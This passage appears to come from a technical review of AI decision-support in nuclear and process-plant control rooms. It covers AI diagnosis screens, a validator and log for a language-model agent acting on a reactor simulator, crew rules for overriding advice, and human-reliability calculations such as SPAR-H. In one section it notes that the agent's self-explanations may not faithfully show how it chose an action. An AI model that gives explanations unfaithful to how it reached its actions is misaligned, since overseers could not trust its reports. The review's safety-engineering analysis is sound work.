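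These were small exploratory trials of normal operation. For emergencies, Halden has so far described a plan for a prototype that would let researchers vary the level of support and how far the procedure adapts, then measure how operators perform. A simpler Halden tool, HELP, displays procedures for small modular reactors. *A Computer-Based Procedure Tool for SMR Control Room Operations* (Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim, 2025) reports a trial in which licensed operators used HELP while running six simulated reactors from one control room. The operators navigated the procedures well, but moving between reactors needs more work, and the tool does not yet use live plant data.

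### AI that suggests a procedure

Nuclear plants have many abnormal operating procedures for disturbances that could grow into emergencies, and a crew has to pick the right one. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a screen on which AI helps with this choice. They started with a decision ladder, a form of task analysis that traces how an operator gets from an alert to an action by observing, identifying the plant's state and weighing alternatives. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide a similar ladder by level of automation.

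Cho and Lee used their ladder to identify seven kinds of information, including the possible diagnoses, the reasons for each and the time left before the reactor trips. A yellow panel shows the most likely procedure. A plant diagram colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and a table shows which of the procedure's entry conditions are true. The operator can select any item to see the live values and trends it is based on.

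The entry-condition table is the most useful part, because an operator can compare each condition with the instruments without knowing how the AI reached its answer. But the layout weakens this protection. The alternative diagnoses and their confidence levels appear only if the operator selects the first answer, and a button beside that answer opens the procedure immediately. A hurried operator could press it without seeing that a second diagnosis was almost as likely. The screen also shows instrument checks only when they find a fault, so an empty space could mean either that the checks found no fault or that they have not run.

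Cho and Lee have not yet tested the design with operators and give no accuracy figures. They plan to connect it to a simulator and measure response time, diagnostic accuracy and situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the software a larger role. A neural network diagnoses the event from 33 reactor-simulator measurements, and this diagnosis starts the procedure support. Other programs locate the steps on the control-room screens, simulate how long an operator would take and estimate the chance of human error. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the system needs human approval to continue. But this safeguard comes after the diagnosis, so if the network picks the wrong event, the system may estimate the risk for the wrong procedure. In *AutoGraph* (2025), earlier work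 from the same group, the operator identified the fault and decided to start the procedure before the software retrieved it.

Kang and Lee keep the AI's diagnosis in a supporting role. Their system selects tasks from live plant readings and scores each safety function from 0 to 100, so that operators can see a function deteriorating before it crosses a limit. They report that it shortened operation time compared with conventional procedures in one scenario, a simulated loss-of-coolant accident. The system saves time by hiding tasks that do not currently apply, so a faulty sensor could hide one that does. As with an alarm filter, operators cannot check items that are not displayed. A short list of the hidden tasks, with the reading that ruled out each one, would help operators check them.

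### Comparing the paths of people and AI

A crew and an AI can both save the plant but take very different routes. In *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, Park, McComb and colleagues (2026) built a log that records the route taken. Their earlier adviser retrieved procedure steps and evidence from more than 600 NRC incident reports. In the new work, a language model acts directly on a simulator.

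Park and colleagues turned a procedure into a network of 99 points, representing steps, conditions and equipment, with 85 links between them. At each step, the model proposes one of 25 kinds of action, and a validator accepts or rejects it. The log records the procedure step, the proposed action, the validator's decision, the reason for any rejection, and the state of the plant before and after. It also includes the model's explanation, but Park and colleagues do not treat this as a true account of how the model chose the action.

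In a test of the log, the validator accepted two actions and rejected four that the researchers had set up to fail. One rejected action would have set a valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another would have tripped the reactor, and was rejected because the current step did not mention a trip. This would be a bad rule for an emergency, when a safe shutdown should be available at every step. The validator also accepted a feedwater valve setting of 1, but a range check would accept 0 too. Checking whether an action serves the purpose of the step remains future work.

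The test does not measure how well the model operates a plant, and Park and colleagues have yet to compare its path with those of human operators. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to start the model and the operators from the same plant state and find the first step at which their paths differ. After that step the two plants are in different states, so later differences may follow from the first one. Adding a third group of operators with an AI adviser would show whether the advice moves people towards the AI's path even when their own would have been better.

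### The reactor procedure, step by step

We can now write a procedure for the hypothetical reactor from earlier, which has a stuck cooling-water valve and about ten minutes between the first alarm and the automatic trip. Stopping the feed makes this reaction die down.

| Part | Instruction | Time after first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Start if either temperature sensor passes the high-alarm setting. | 0 minutes |
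| Immediate action | Stop the feed and confirm that its flow falls to zero. | By 1 minute |
| Safety check | Read both temperature sensors and the cooling-water flow. If the temperature is still rising at 5 minutes, trip the reactor. | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Diagnosis | Decide whether the fault is in the cooling, the stirrer or a sensor. | Once the feed is off |
| Branch | For lost cooling, open the bypass around the valve. For a stopped stirrer, leave it stopped and call the process engineer. If the sensors disagree, act on the higher reading. | After diagnosis |
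| Hold point | Keep the feed off until the supervisor confirms normal cooling flow and a steady temperature. | No limit |
| Exit | Go to the restart procedure, or to the post-trip procedure if the reactor has tripped. | No limit |

An adviser that correctly predicts the loss of cooling can let the operator start the emergency procedure early. If the prediction is false, acting on it loses some production. If the prediction is late or never comes, the alarm still triggers the procedure. The dangerous case is a message that the sensor is faulty and no action is needed, which contradicts the entry condition. The operator should start the procedure anyway, because advice can justify starting it early but never delaying or skipping it.

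When an alarm requires the operator to stop the feed as an immediate action, correct advice to stop adds little. The operator ignores wrong advice to continue because it conflicts with the written procedure. Missing advice makes no difference, and late advice to stop is harmless because the operator has already done so. The drawback of requiring an immediate stop is that false alarms cause unnecessary stops, and restarting a process has its own hazards, as in the Texas City accident.

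Suppose that during the safety check the adviser still shows a sensor fault, but the second temperature sensor and the water flow contradict it. The operator then continues with the procedure. If the adviser correctly reports lost cooling but the flow meter has stuck at a normal reading, the rising temperature still leads to a trip at five minutes. Late advice is harder to handle, because a message that appears at minute four may rest on readings from minute one, before the feed stopped. The screen should therefore show the time of the readings. If no message appears, the operator can do the whole check from ordinary instruments.

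**Diagnosis.** The adviser can help most at this stage, because a stuck valve is hard to find while the pump shows as running. With the right answer, the operator can go straight to the bypass. A wrong answer wastes time, but the feed is already off. If the answer is late or missing, the operator works through the three possible faults. If the adviser names a cause the procedure has no branch for, such as contaminated feed, the operator should keep watching the safety readings and call the engineer.

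At the branch step, if the stirrer has stopped, the adviser may still recommend the hazardous restart described earlier. The written branch prohibits the restart and takes precedence over the advice. Correct advice to open the bypass matches the procedure, and the operator can open it without the adviser. Late advice to close the bypass, based on readings from before the cooling returned to normal, could undo the recovery.

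**Hold point and exit.** With the feed off, the temperature returns to normal even though the valve is still stuck, so an adviser that relies mainly on temperature might now recommend resuming the feed. The supervisor has to see normal cooling flow before restarting, even if the advice is correct. Late or missing advice at this point only leads to lost production. The crew should treat the event as over when the written exit conditions are met, not when a message clears.

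### Drafting rules for AI advice

Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) proposes five controls against automation bias. A qualified person forms an initial view before seeing the AI's conclusion. The AI displays its uncertainty and limits prominently and links each finding to its evidence. Staff periodically do the work without AI. Named people take responsibility for each judgement. Managers monitor how often staff accept the AI's output and whether they catch errors planted to test them.

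These need adapting for a control room because Stein wrote them for people who review risk assessments and regulatory documents over months. Published work does not appear to settle which source should prevail when sources conflict, or when a crew should ignore an adviser. The rules below for both are inferences from the reactor example and past accidents.

| Rule | Wording for the reactor procedure | Basis |
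|---|---|---|
| Rank the sources | "If advice conflicts with this procedure, follow the procedure. Only the shift supervisor may approve a departure, and must name the readings that justify it." | Inferred |
| Check safety functions independently | "Before following advice to delay, restart or bypass anything, read both temperature sensors and the cooling-water flow." | Inferred from symptom-based procedures |
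| Form a view first | "Mark the suspected cause, then open the advice panel." | Stein, adapted |
| State when to ignore the adviser | "Close the panel for the rest of the event if staff have reported one of its instruments as faulty, if its readings are over 30 seconds old, or if the plant does not respond as it predicted." | Inferred |
| Keep a complete path without it | "The crew can complete every step from the paper copy and the ordinary displays." | Stein, adapted; IEEE 1786 has a similar condition for automatic sequences |
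| Practise with it switched off | "Each crew runs this procedure without the adviser twice a year." | Stein, adapted; the interval is illustrative |
| Re-validate after an update | "This procedure is valid only with adviser version 4.2." | Inferred |

Ranking the procedure first has a drawback, because crews sometimes know better. In a Halden study that Fernandes and colleagues cite, 67% of the crews' deliberate departures from the current step had positive consequences. The rule therefore lets the supervisor depart from the procedure, but requires evidence from the plant, and the adviser's agreement does not count as evidence. The procedure also has to be workable. At Texas City, the written steps did not account for a real problem with the furnace, and operators routinely broke them. If the advice and the procedure keep conflicting, engineers should find out which one is wrong and fix it.

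The independent check would have helped at both Texas City and Milford Haven, where comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have revealed that it was filling. But the Texas City control system showed the two flows on different screens, so the imbalance was easy to miss. A required check works only if the display lets operators do it quickly, and the analyst should confirm that it does for every reading the procedure mentions.

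The conditions for ignoring the adviser would have worked at Texas City but not at Milford Haven. Operators at Texas City had already reported the level instrument as faulty, so the crew would have closed the adviser's panel. At Milford Haven nobody knew that the valve signal was false, so the adviser would have stayed on the screen with a wrong input. The conditions only catch faults that somebody has noticed or that show up in the plant's response, so the crew also needs the independent check.

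Operators cannot form their own view before consulting the adviser if it gives the first warning, as Honeywell's assistant is intended to do. The screen could then show the unusual readings a moment before the suggested cause. In a crew of two, one operator could work from the instruments while the other reads the advice. Neither arrangement protects against a false reading that both the operators and the software rely on.

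The AP1000 study shows why operators need more than a paper copy of the procedure to work without the adviser. If they lose the system in the middle of an event, they also need to know which step they have reached, so they should mark each step on paper or on a separate display. Practice should include sessions in which the adviser fails halfway through and sessions with wrong advice, which trainers can plant safely on a simulator. Stein notes that in aviation, training works better when people experience deliberate failures than when they only hear that failures are possible. OSHA requires refresher training at least every three years, which would be too seldom for an adviser that changes every few months.

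After an update, engineers can replay recorded faults, as Vyas and colleagues recommend, and list every procedure step where the advice has changed. A new version might be more accurate on average but take 40 seconds longer to answer or recommend restarting the stirrer. A desk review may be enough if the content, wording and timing of the advice are the same in every replay. If any of these has changed at a safety-related step, operators should try the procedure again before the plant relies on the new version.

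### Finding time for the checks

An operator with ten minutes may reasonably object to a procedure that adds checks. The half-time rule from Bridges and colleagues leaves five minutes for the whole response. If the advice takes about three minutes, as the model's action did in Alhazmi's episode, and the operator spends a minute reading it and another checking it, the feed is still running when the five minutes are up.

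In the reactor procedure, the feed stops within one minute and the checks come afterwards, so they delay the repair and the restart but not the action that keeps the reactor safe. Advice to stop the feed needs no further check, because an unnecessary stop only interrupts production and requires a restart. The operator does need to check advice to keep feeding, restart the stirrer or bypass a protection. Stein similarly reserves independent verification for conclusions where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the effort.

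This does not work where every action is dangerous in some circumstances. Restarting the stirrer is the dangerous choice in this reactor, but in another process leaving it off might let a hot spot grow. The crew then needs a correct diagnosis before acting and may not have time to check it. An accurate adviser would be most valuable in this situation, but the crew would also be least able to catch its errors.

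Engineers can find out whether the checks fit within the five minutes by timing several crews, including the slowest, on a simulator. If the crews cannot finish in time, engineers can put the necessary readings on one screen, set the alarm to sound earlier or have the safety instrumented system take the first action automatically. Dropping the checks would also save time, but the plant would then depend on the adviser being right.

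## How human-reliability methods treat an AI adviser

A procedure can require a crew to check the adviser, but a safety analysis also has to estimate how often the crew will fail anyway. Boring, Park and Ulrich (2019), in *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents*, count roughly 60 methods for making such estimates. None of the main ones has a category for an AI adviser, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat it as part of the display, a way of making the task simpler, a tool that needs training, or a member of the team. This choice can change the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

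### The steps of an analysis

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which runs the Halden project, helped develop Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry. IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project* divides an analysis into seven steps, and most methods follow a similar order.

The analyst first defines the accident scenario and identifies the human actions that matter in it. In the hypothetical reactor, the operator has to stop the feed after the cooling-water valve sticks. The "human failure event" is that the feed is still running when the temperature reaches the trip setting. An operator can fail this way with good advice, bad advice or none, so adding an adviser does not change the definition. The analyst should also look for mistakes made before the emergency, which Bye notes are known as type A failures. An example is an engineer connecting the adviser to a faulty sensor.

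The second step is collecting information from site visits, interviews and documents, and the third is the task analysis. The analyst then goes through the task and lists the possible errors, their consequences, the chances to recover from them and the conditions that make each error more likely. An AI adviser mostly adds new causes of familiar errors. For example, operators have always diagnosed some faults too late, but now they might do so because they were waiting for a message from the adviser.

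In the fifth step, the analyst links the errors in a logical model. In the sixth, the analyst calculates a probability, which goes into the plant's risk model alongside equipment failure rates. The last step is to find ways to reduce the errors.

An analyst who skips the early steps of a human-reliability analysis can end up calculating the wrong thing. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 analyse a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The model's knowledge of the plant systems and procedures was good, but it listed six failures without writing the required narrative, timeline or task analysis. Two experts found that it had separated actions that belong together, such as cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, which a crew alternates between. Much stronger models are now available, but the experts' objections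 apply equally to a person who skips the same steps.

### How SPAR-H works

SPAR-H is a simple and widely used method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. The method covers only the calculation, so the analyst must define the human failure event first.

The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines "diagnosis" as all the thinking, from interpreting readings to simply deciding to act. "Action" means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. Most events involve both, so the analyst normally calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

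The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors and multiplies the base probability by the value for each.

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Differences for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 | None |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 | No "obvious" level |
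| Experience and training | Low: 10; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 | Low: 3 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5; nominal: 1; diagnostic or symptom-based: 0.5 | No "diagnostic or symptom-based" level |
| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 | None |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 | Poor: 5; good: 0.5 |

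A factor stays at 1 unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and believes it has a real effect on performance. Whaley and colleagues also warn against double counting. If a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should normally penalise the complexity or the shortage of time, but not both.

Several adverse factors together can produce a "probability" above 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction. If *b* is the base probability and *M* is the product of the eight multipliers, the corrected probability is:

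*P* = *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1)

The correction multiplies the odds of failure by *M*, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it. The 2005 manual applies it when three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it only when the uncorrected result would exceed 1, so two analysts can get different answers from identical ratings.

Finally, the analyst adjusts for any dependence on earlier failures and checks that the result is at least 0.00001. Whaley and colleagues justify this floor by noting that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance each hour of dying from a heart attack, so an error probability that small would have to account for the operator's death.

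### SPAR-H in the reactor example

Suppose the plant has not adopted the procedure that stops the feed at the first alarm, so the operator has to work out that the cooling has failed. The alarm flood and the rising temperature make stress high (a multiplier of 2). The pump still shows as running, which makes the diagnosis moderately complex (also 2). The other factors are nominal. Without an adviser, the probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. The action part adds only 0.004 and the adviser barely affects it, so the figures below cover diagnosis alone.

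If the analyst rates the adviser as a good interface (a multiplier of 0.5), the operator's probability of failure halves, from 0.04 to 0.02. If the analyst rates it as misleading (a multiplier of 50), the combined multiplier is 200 and the uncorrected result is 2. The correction reduces this to 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67, which is almost seventeen times the probability without the adviser.

In the plant's risk model, this difference changes how often the automatic trip has to act. If the cooling fails once every 11 years, the trip has to act about once every 275 years without an adviser, once every 550 years with a good one and once every 16 years with a misleading one. A British site might not be able to claim any benefit even from the good adviser, because HSE's usual figure of 0.1 for operator failure is already more pessimistic than the 0.04 for an operator with no adviser.

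Neither label fits well. Whaley and colleagues describe a good interface as one that is easy to see, use and understand, and an adviser can meet that description while giving the wrong diagnosis. Their "missing or misleading" level includes faulty indications, but they also say it applies when the required information is unavailable from any source. In the reactor, the temperature sensors and flow meter still work, so a second analyst could rate the same wrong advice as a poor interface (10). This rating gives 0.29 with the 2005 correction rule, or 0.40 with the 2011 rule.

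Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that analysts could account for an AI adviser under complexity, training or teamwork, as well as under the interface. SPAR-H includes teamwork in work processes. Automation bias might also come under fitness for duty, because Whaley and colleagues count an overconfident operator as having degraded fitness. The table below uses the 2005 correction rule.

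| How the analyst rates the adviser | Change to the multipliers | Probability of failed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the diagnosis obvious | Complexity falls from 2 to 0.1 | 0.002 |
| It makes the task simpler | Complexity falls from 2 to 1 | 0.02 |
| It is a good interface | Interface 0.5 | 0.02 |
| It improves teamwork | Work processes 0.8 | 0.03 |
| It has no effect | None | 0.04 |
| It disrupts teamwork | Work processes 2 | 0.07 |
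| It makes operators overconfident | Fitness 5 | 0.17 |
| Operators have had little training with it | Training 10 | 0.29 |
| It is a poor interface | Interface 10 | 0.29 |
| It is misleading | Interface 50 | 0.67 |

The highest result is more than 300 times the lowest, although the reactor, operator and fault are the same throughout. The guidance does rule out some of these ratings. For example, an analyst can call a diagnosis obvious only if there is a single event, the indications are clear and the operators have met the situation before, at least in training. An alarm flood with a misleading pump signal does not meet these conditions. A vendor could argue that the adviser makes the indications clear only by assuming that the adviser is right.

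An early warning that gives the reactor's operator 15 to 20 minutes instead of 10 raises a similar problem, since its benefit under SPAR-H depends on whether 10 minutes was already enough. If it was, SPAR-H gives no credit for the warning, because "extra time" for diagnosis starts at 30 minutes. If 10 minutes was barely adequate, the warning could make the time nominal and cut the error probability by a factor of ten before any correction.

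A symptom-based procedure has a multiplier of 0.5, the same as a good interface. The plant could get the same improvement in its calculated error probability by telling operators to stop the feed whenever the temperature alarm sounds, without adding a new source of wrong diagnoses. Whaley and colleagues allow this credit only when there is clear evidence that the procedure helps operators diagnose a difficult situation quickly. Analysts should require at least as much evidence before crediting an adviser.

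### Where the multipliers came from

The 2005 manual does not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) traced most of them to THERP. THERP, whose handbook appeared in 1983, is a method for nuclear control rooms in which operators read gauges and indicator lights on fixed panels.

The multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface was therefore not calibrated on software that gives advice. A broken gauge shows a wrong number, but an AI adviser can also add a plausible explanation, which might make the operator less likely to check, or list the readings it relied on, which might make checking easier. The right multiplier for wrong advice could be higher or lower than 50.

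The problem predates AI. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, found that safety cases for new reactors typically still used methods older than computer displays. Earlier work for the regulator had shown that these methods can perform poorly when operators work through computers. The reviewers concluded that methods for predicting errors of thought were not fully developed, so a plant should rely more on showing that its designers had looked for errors thoroughly and removed them. By the same reasoning, a list of the ways an AI adviser could mislead an operator, with a remedy for each, is better evidence than a multiplier of 0.5.

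### How other methods would include an adviser

In THERP, the analyst finds the table entry that best matches the task. The tables are most detailed for physical actions and reading instruments, and contain little about reasoning. For diagnosis, the handbook bases its estimates mainly on time. Its standard estimate is that a control-room crew has a 0.1 chance of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event within 10 minutes, and a 0.01 chance within 20. An early warning that gives the crew 20 minutes instead of 10 could therefore cut the estimated chance of failure tenfold under THERP, where SPAR-H might give no reduction. But the tables contain no entry for reading a machine's diagnosis and deciding whether to believe it.

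**HEART**, a British method from the 1980s, assigns each task to a general type with its own base probability of error. The analyst then picks from a list of "error-producing conditions" and judges how strongly each applies. The analyst could treat an AI adviser as unreliable instrumentation, which multiplies the error probability by at most 1.6. But that figure is for instruments whose unreliability people notice, whereas an adviser does the most damage when its errors go unnoticed. HEART's conditions for poor feedback and a lack of independent checks may describe the problem better.

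**CREAM**, Erik Hollnagel's method from 1998, divides a task into observation, interpretation, planning and execution. An analyst would most obviously enter an adviser under the condition "adequacy of man-machine interface and operational support". In the weights that Boring and colleagues reproduce, a bad rating for this condition multiplies the probability of observation and execution errors by five but has no effect on interpretation or planning, the functions an adviser is meant to support. The probability of a faulty diagnosis would therefore stay at its base value of 0.2 whether the advice was excellent or terrible. If the analyst entered the adviser under training instead, the probability could range from 0.1 to 1.

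**Petro-HRA** adapts SPAR-H for the petroleum industry. It uses a single base error probability of 0.01 and nine factors, including one for teamwork. An analyst who treats the adviser as a teammate can multiply the probability by up to 50, while the nearest factor in SPAR-H has a maximum multiplier of 2 for diagnosis. In both methods, the best possible interface has a multiplier of 0.5.

In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst would enter the adviser under whichever of the method's functions it affects. The experts who reviewed Hildebrandt and Arigi's test pointed out that each of the method's 20 factors either has no effect or makes failure more likely. A good adviser can therefore lower the estimated chance of failure only by removing something harmful, such as an alarm flood, or by giving the crew more time. This is a sensible rule for new technology because the analyst has to name the problem that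 the adviser solves.

**Phoenix** represents the crew's response as a branching tree, breaks each failure into possible causes and connects the causes to working conditions through a network of probabilities. A version called Phoenix-PRO covers refineries and petrochemical plants. The conditions include the interface, the team and bias, so an analyst could show that an adviser improves the display but makes the crew less willing to look elsewhere for information. The analyst would still have to supply probabilities for those links.

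These methods can disagree widely even without AI. Boring and colleagues applied SPAR-H and Petro-HRA to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, in which the crew failed to notice oil and gas entering the well. From the same evidence, SPAR-H gave a probability of 0.11 for this failure and Petro-HRA gave 1.0. They say nobody has validated either result, so it is impossible to tell which is more accurate. A plant that compares its risk with and without an adviser should at least use the same method for both.

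### Do existing methods still apply?

Skogstad and colleagues identify three challenges for traditional methods, based on their own experience and interviews. The first is quantifying the AI's effect. Existing factors have no values for it, developers may not be able to predict how a complex model will behave, and the analysis soon goes out of date if the model keeps learning. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors designed for AI.

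The second challenge is that AI changes the operator's job. As a system improves, people may rely on it more and understand it less, until they are supervising it in name only. Skogstad and colleagues think current methods work well for ordinary supervision. They worry about jobs in which a person almost never acts but must suddenly take over, because analysts can easily overestimate how well the person will do.

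The third challenge is indirect effects. A company may cut staff because it has bought an adviser, operators may lose skill or status, and training may fall behind the software. An analyst could miss these changes because they happen outside the emergency being studied.

Bye is more confident in existing methods. He argues that the human's role in relation to the technology is what matters, and that AI may introduce no new kinds of failure compared with older automation. Most modern methods start from what the person has to do, so analysts can still use them. Bye gives reasons for this but no data or worked case.

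The five cases in the reactor example can be used to test both positions. They reduce to three situations, each with its own error probability: the advice is right, it is wrong, or there is none. When there is advice, the operator succeeds or fails by following or rejecting it.

When the advice is right, the operator fails by rejecting it. SPAR-H already covers a similar case. Whaley and colleagues rate an instrument as missing or misleading if its history is so bad that operators ignore it even when it is correct. This supports Bye, because analysts described disuse long before language models existed. But the multiplier of 50 for that rating would be too high here. An operator who ignores the adviser still has the ordinary instruments, so they should do about as well as one who never had it and fail about 4% of the time.

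When the advice is wrong and the operator follows it, the failure is a faulty diagnosis. Every method covers this, so Bye is right again about the type of failure. The error probability is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 0.04, if operators routinely check the flow meter, to 0.67, if the analyst calls the interface misleading. If the operator rejects the advice but loses several minutes checking it, the analyst can rate the remaining time as barely adequate, which gives 0.29.

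The third situation causes the most trouble. On the day the plant installs the adviser, losing it should return the operator's error probability to 0.04. After five years of relying on it, the operator may be so out of practice that "low" training is a fairer rating, which raises the probability to 0.29. The method can produce both numbers but has no rule for when to switch from one to the other, so someone has to test the operators periodically without the adviser and update the analysis.

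Bye's argument therefore holds for finding and describing failures, but Skogstad and colleagues are right to doubt the probabilities. A plant can keep its existing method, analyse the three situations separately, report a range for each and repeat the work when the software or staffing changes. Skogstad and colleagues also suggest dynamic methods, which simulate an event as it unfolds. These could show how waiting for advice reduces the time left for checking it, but they would need the same missing data on how operators respond.

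### What data exist

All the methods described here predate the use of language models as control-room advisers, so none of their standard values comes from crews who worked with one. The NRC's SACADA system records how crews perform in simulator training, and analysts use its data with IDHEAS-ECA. Plants could record sessions with an adviser in the same way. Hildebrandt and Arigi's test does not provide data on crews working with an adviser, because its model acted as the analyst and advised no operators. Studies in which language models play the crew do not provide it either, because the errors are the model's.

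To set a multiplier for an adviser, researchers would have to compare similar crews with and without it in the same event, separately for right and wrong advice. Small benefits are hard to detect. If the true error probability is 0.04 without the adviser and 0.02 with right advice, researchers would need about 1,100 simulator runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If wrong advice raises the probability to 0.67, about ten runs per group would be enough.

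A single plant could manage about 20 runs in total and repeat them after a major software update, but it could not manage 2,200. The plant can therefore find out fairly quickly whether wrong advice is very dangerous, though it will probably have to pool data with other sites to justify the 0.5 for a good interface.

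## Calculating the joint failure of operator and AI adviser

An analyst who has separate error probabilities for right, wrong and missing advice has to combine them into one number for the plant's risk model. That number depends on how often the adviser is wrong and on whether it tends to be wrong in the same emergencies that operators find hard.

### The basic formula

Suppose for now that the adviser always shows something, and that its advice is wrong with probability *q*. The operator fails with probability *r* after right advice and *w* after wrong advice. The joint failure probability is then:

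*P* = (1 − *q*)*r* + *qw*

Let *u* be the probability that the operator fails without an adviser. The adviser helps only if *P* is below *u*. As long as wrong advice is more dangerous than right advice, this means:

*q* < (*u* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. With the invented values *u* = 0.05, *r* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.30, it is 0.04 / 0.29, or about 0.14. If the adviser is wrong in 2% of emergencies, joint failure is about 0.016, roughly a third of what it was without the adviser. If the adviser is wrong in 20%, joint failure is 0.068, and the plant would be safer without it.

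In the 2% case, halving the adviser's error rate, *q*, cuts joint failure from 0.016 to 0.013. Halving *w*, by training operators to catch more wrong advice, has almost the same effect. But lowering *q* may raise *w*, because operators may check a more accurate adviser less. If *q* falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while *w* rises from 0.30 to 0.60, joint failure stays at about 0.016.

Right advice may not make *r* lower than *u*. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) examine software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Earlier studies had found that the software helped or made no difference on average, but Alberdi and colleagues found that it increased errors by some readers on some cases. They suggest that one reason is that false marks take time and attention to dismiss, so the reader searches the rest of the image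 less thoroughly. This can happen even when the software has marked the cancer correctly. If false warnings distracted a control-room crew so much that *r* exceeded *u*, the break-even rate would be negative, and the plant would be better off without the adviser however rarely its advice was wrong.

### Why averages mislead

The formula is correct for a single type of emergency, but it can give the wrong answer if an analyst uses averages across different types. In the next example, also invented, 90% of emergencies are familiar and 10% are unfamiliar.

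| | Familiar (90%) | Unfamiliar (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong (*q*) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Operator fails after right advice (*r*) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operator fails after wrong advice (*w*) | 0.244 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Joint failure | 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.026 |

The averages of *q*, *r* and *w* are the same as before, and the formula gives 0.016. The true figure is 0.026, over 60% higher. All the wrong advice comes in unfamiliar emergencies, where operators are worst at catching it, so the reassuring 0.244 never applies. The difference of 0.010 is the covariance of *q* and *w*, which measures how far they rise and fall together.

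The overall failure rate is still lower than the 0.05 without an adviser, but the adviser can raise the rate in unfamiliar emergencies. If operators alone would also fail in 5% of unfamiliar emergencies, the adviser more than triples their failure rate there. If they would fail in 30% of unfamiliar emergencies and 2.2% of familiar ones, which also averages 5%, the adviser lowers the failure rate in both. The analyst therefore has to split *u* by type of emergency as well.

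The same calculation can help a designer decide when an adviser should withhold advice. If *u* = 0.05 in unfamiliar emergencies, the break-even rate is about 0.05, so an adviser that is wrong 20% of the time should withhold its advice. If *u* = 0.30, the break-even rate is 0.37, and the same adviser is better than none. Both results assume that the adviser can detect an unfamiliar emergency, and that operators perform as well when it withholds advice as they would if the plant had never installed it.

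### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

A quicker calculation treats the operator and the AI as independent safeguards that both have to fail. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Multiplying their miss rates, 20% and 30%, gives a joint failure rate of 6%. This figure doesn't account for two problems Radpour warns about: errors can be correlated, and people may not act on the AI's prompts.

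Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives *qu*. The joint-failure formula reduces to *qu* only if *r* is zero and *w* equals *u*, meaning that operators always accept right advice and fail no more often after wrong advice than they do on average without any. With the first set of invented values and *q* = 0.02, multiplying gives 0.001, about one-sixteenth of the correct 0.016.

Real data show how large the error can be. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, compiled results from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. Their published counts give these rates:

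| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Clinician wrong before seeing the AI's answer | 23% |
| AI wrong | 27% |
| Both wrong, if their errors were independent | 6% |
| Both actually wrong | 13% |
| Final decision wrong | 20% |

The rise from 6% to 13% occurs because the same cases tend to be hard for both the clinician and the AI. Clinicians working alone were wrong on 48% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but on only 14% of those it got right. Most of the rise from 13% to 20% comes from cases where either the clinician or the AI had the right answer, but the clinician chose the wrong one.

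The counts also give *r* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.58, for a break-even rate of about 0.34. The AI therefore still helped, even though it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The high *w* overstates the harm of wrong advice. These clinicians would have failed on 48% of the same cases without it, so the advice added only about ten percentage points to their failure rate.

In all seven studies, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, although in four they did worse than the AI alone. The clinicians always committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A control-room operator with ten minutes to act may not do this, so analysts should not apply these rates to a plant.

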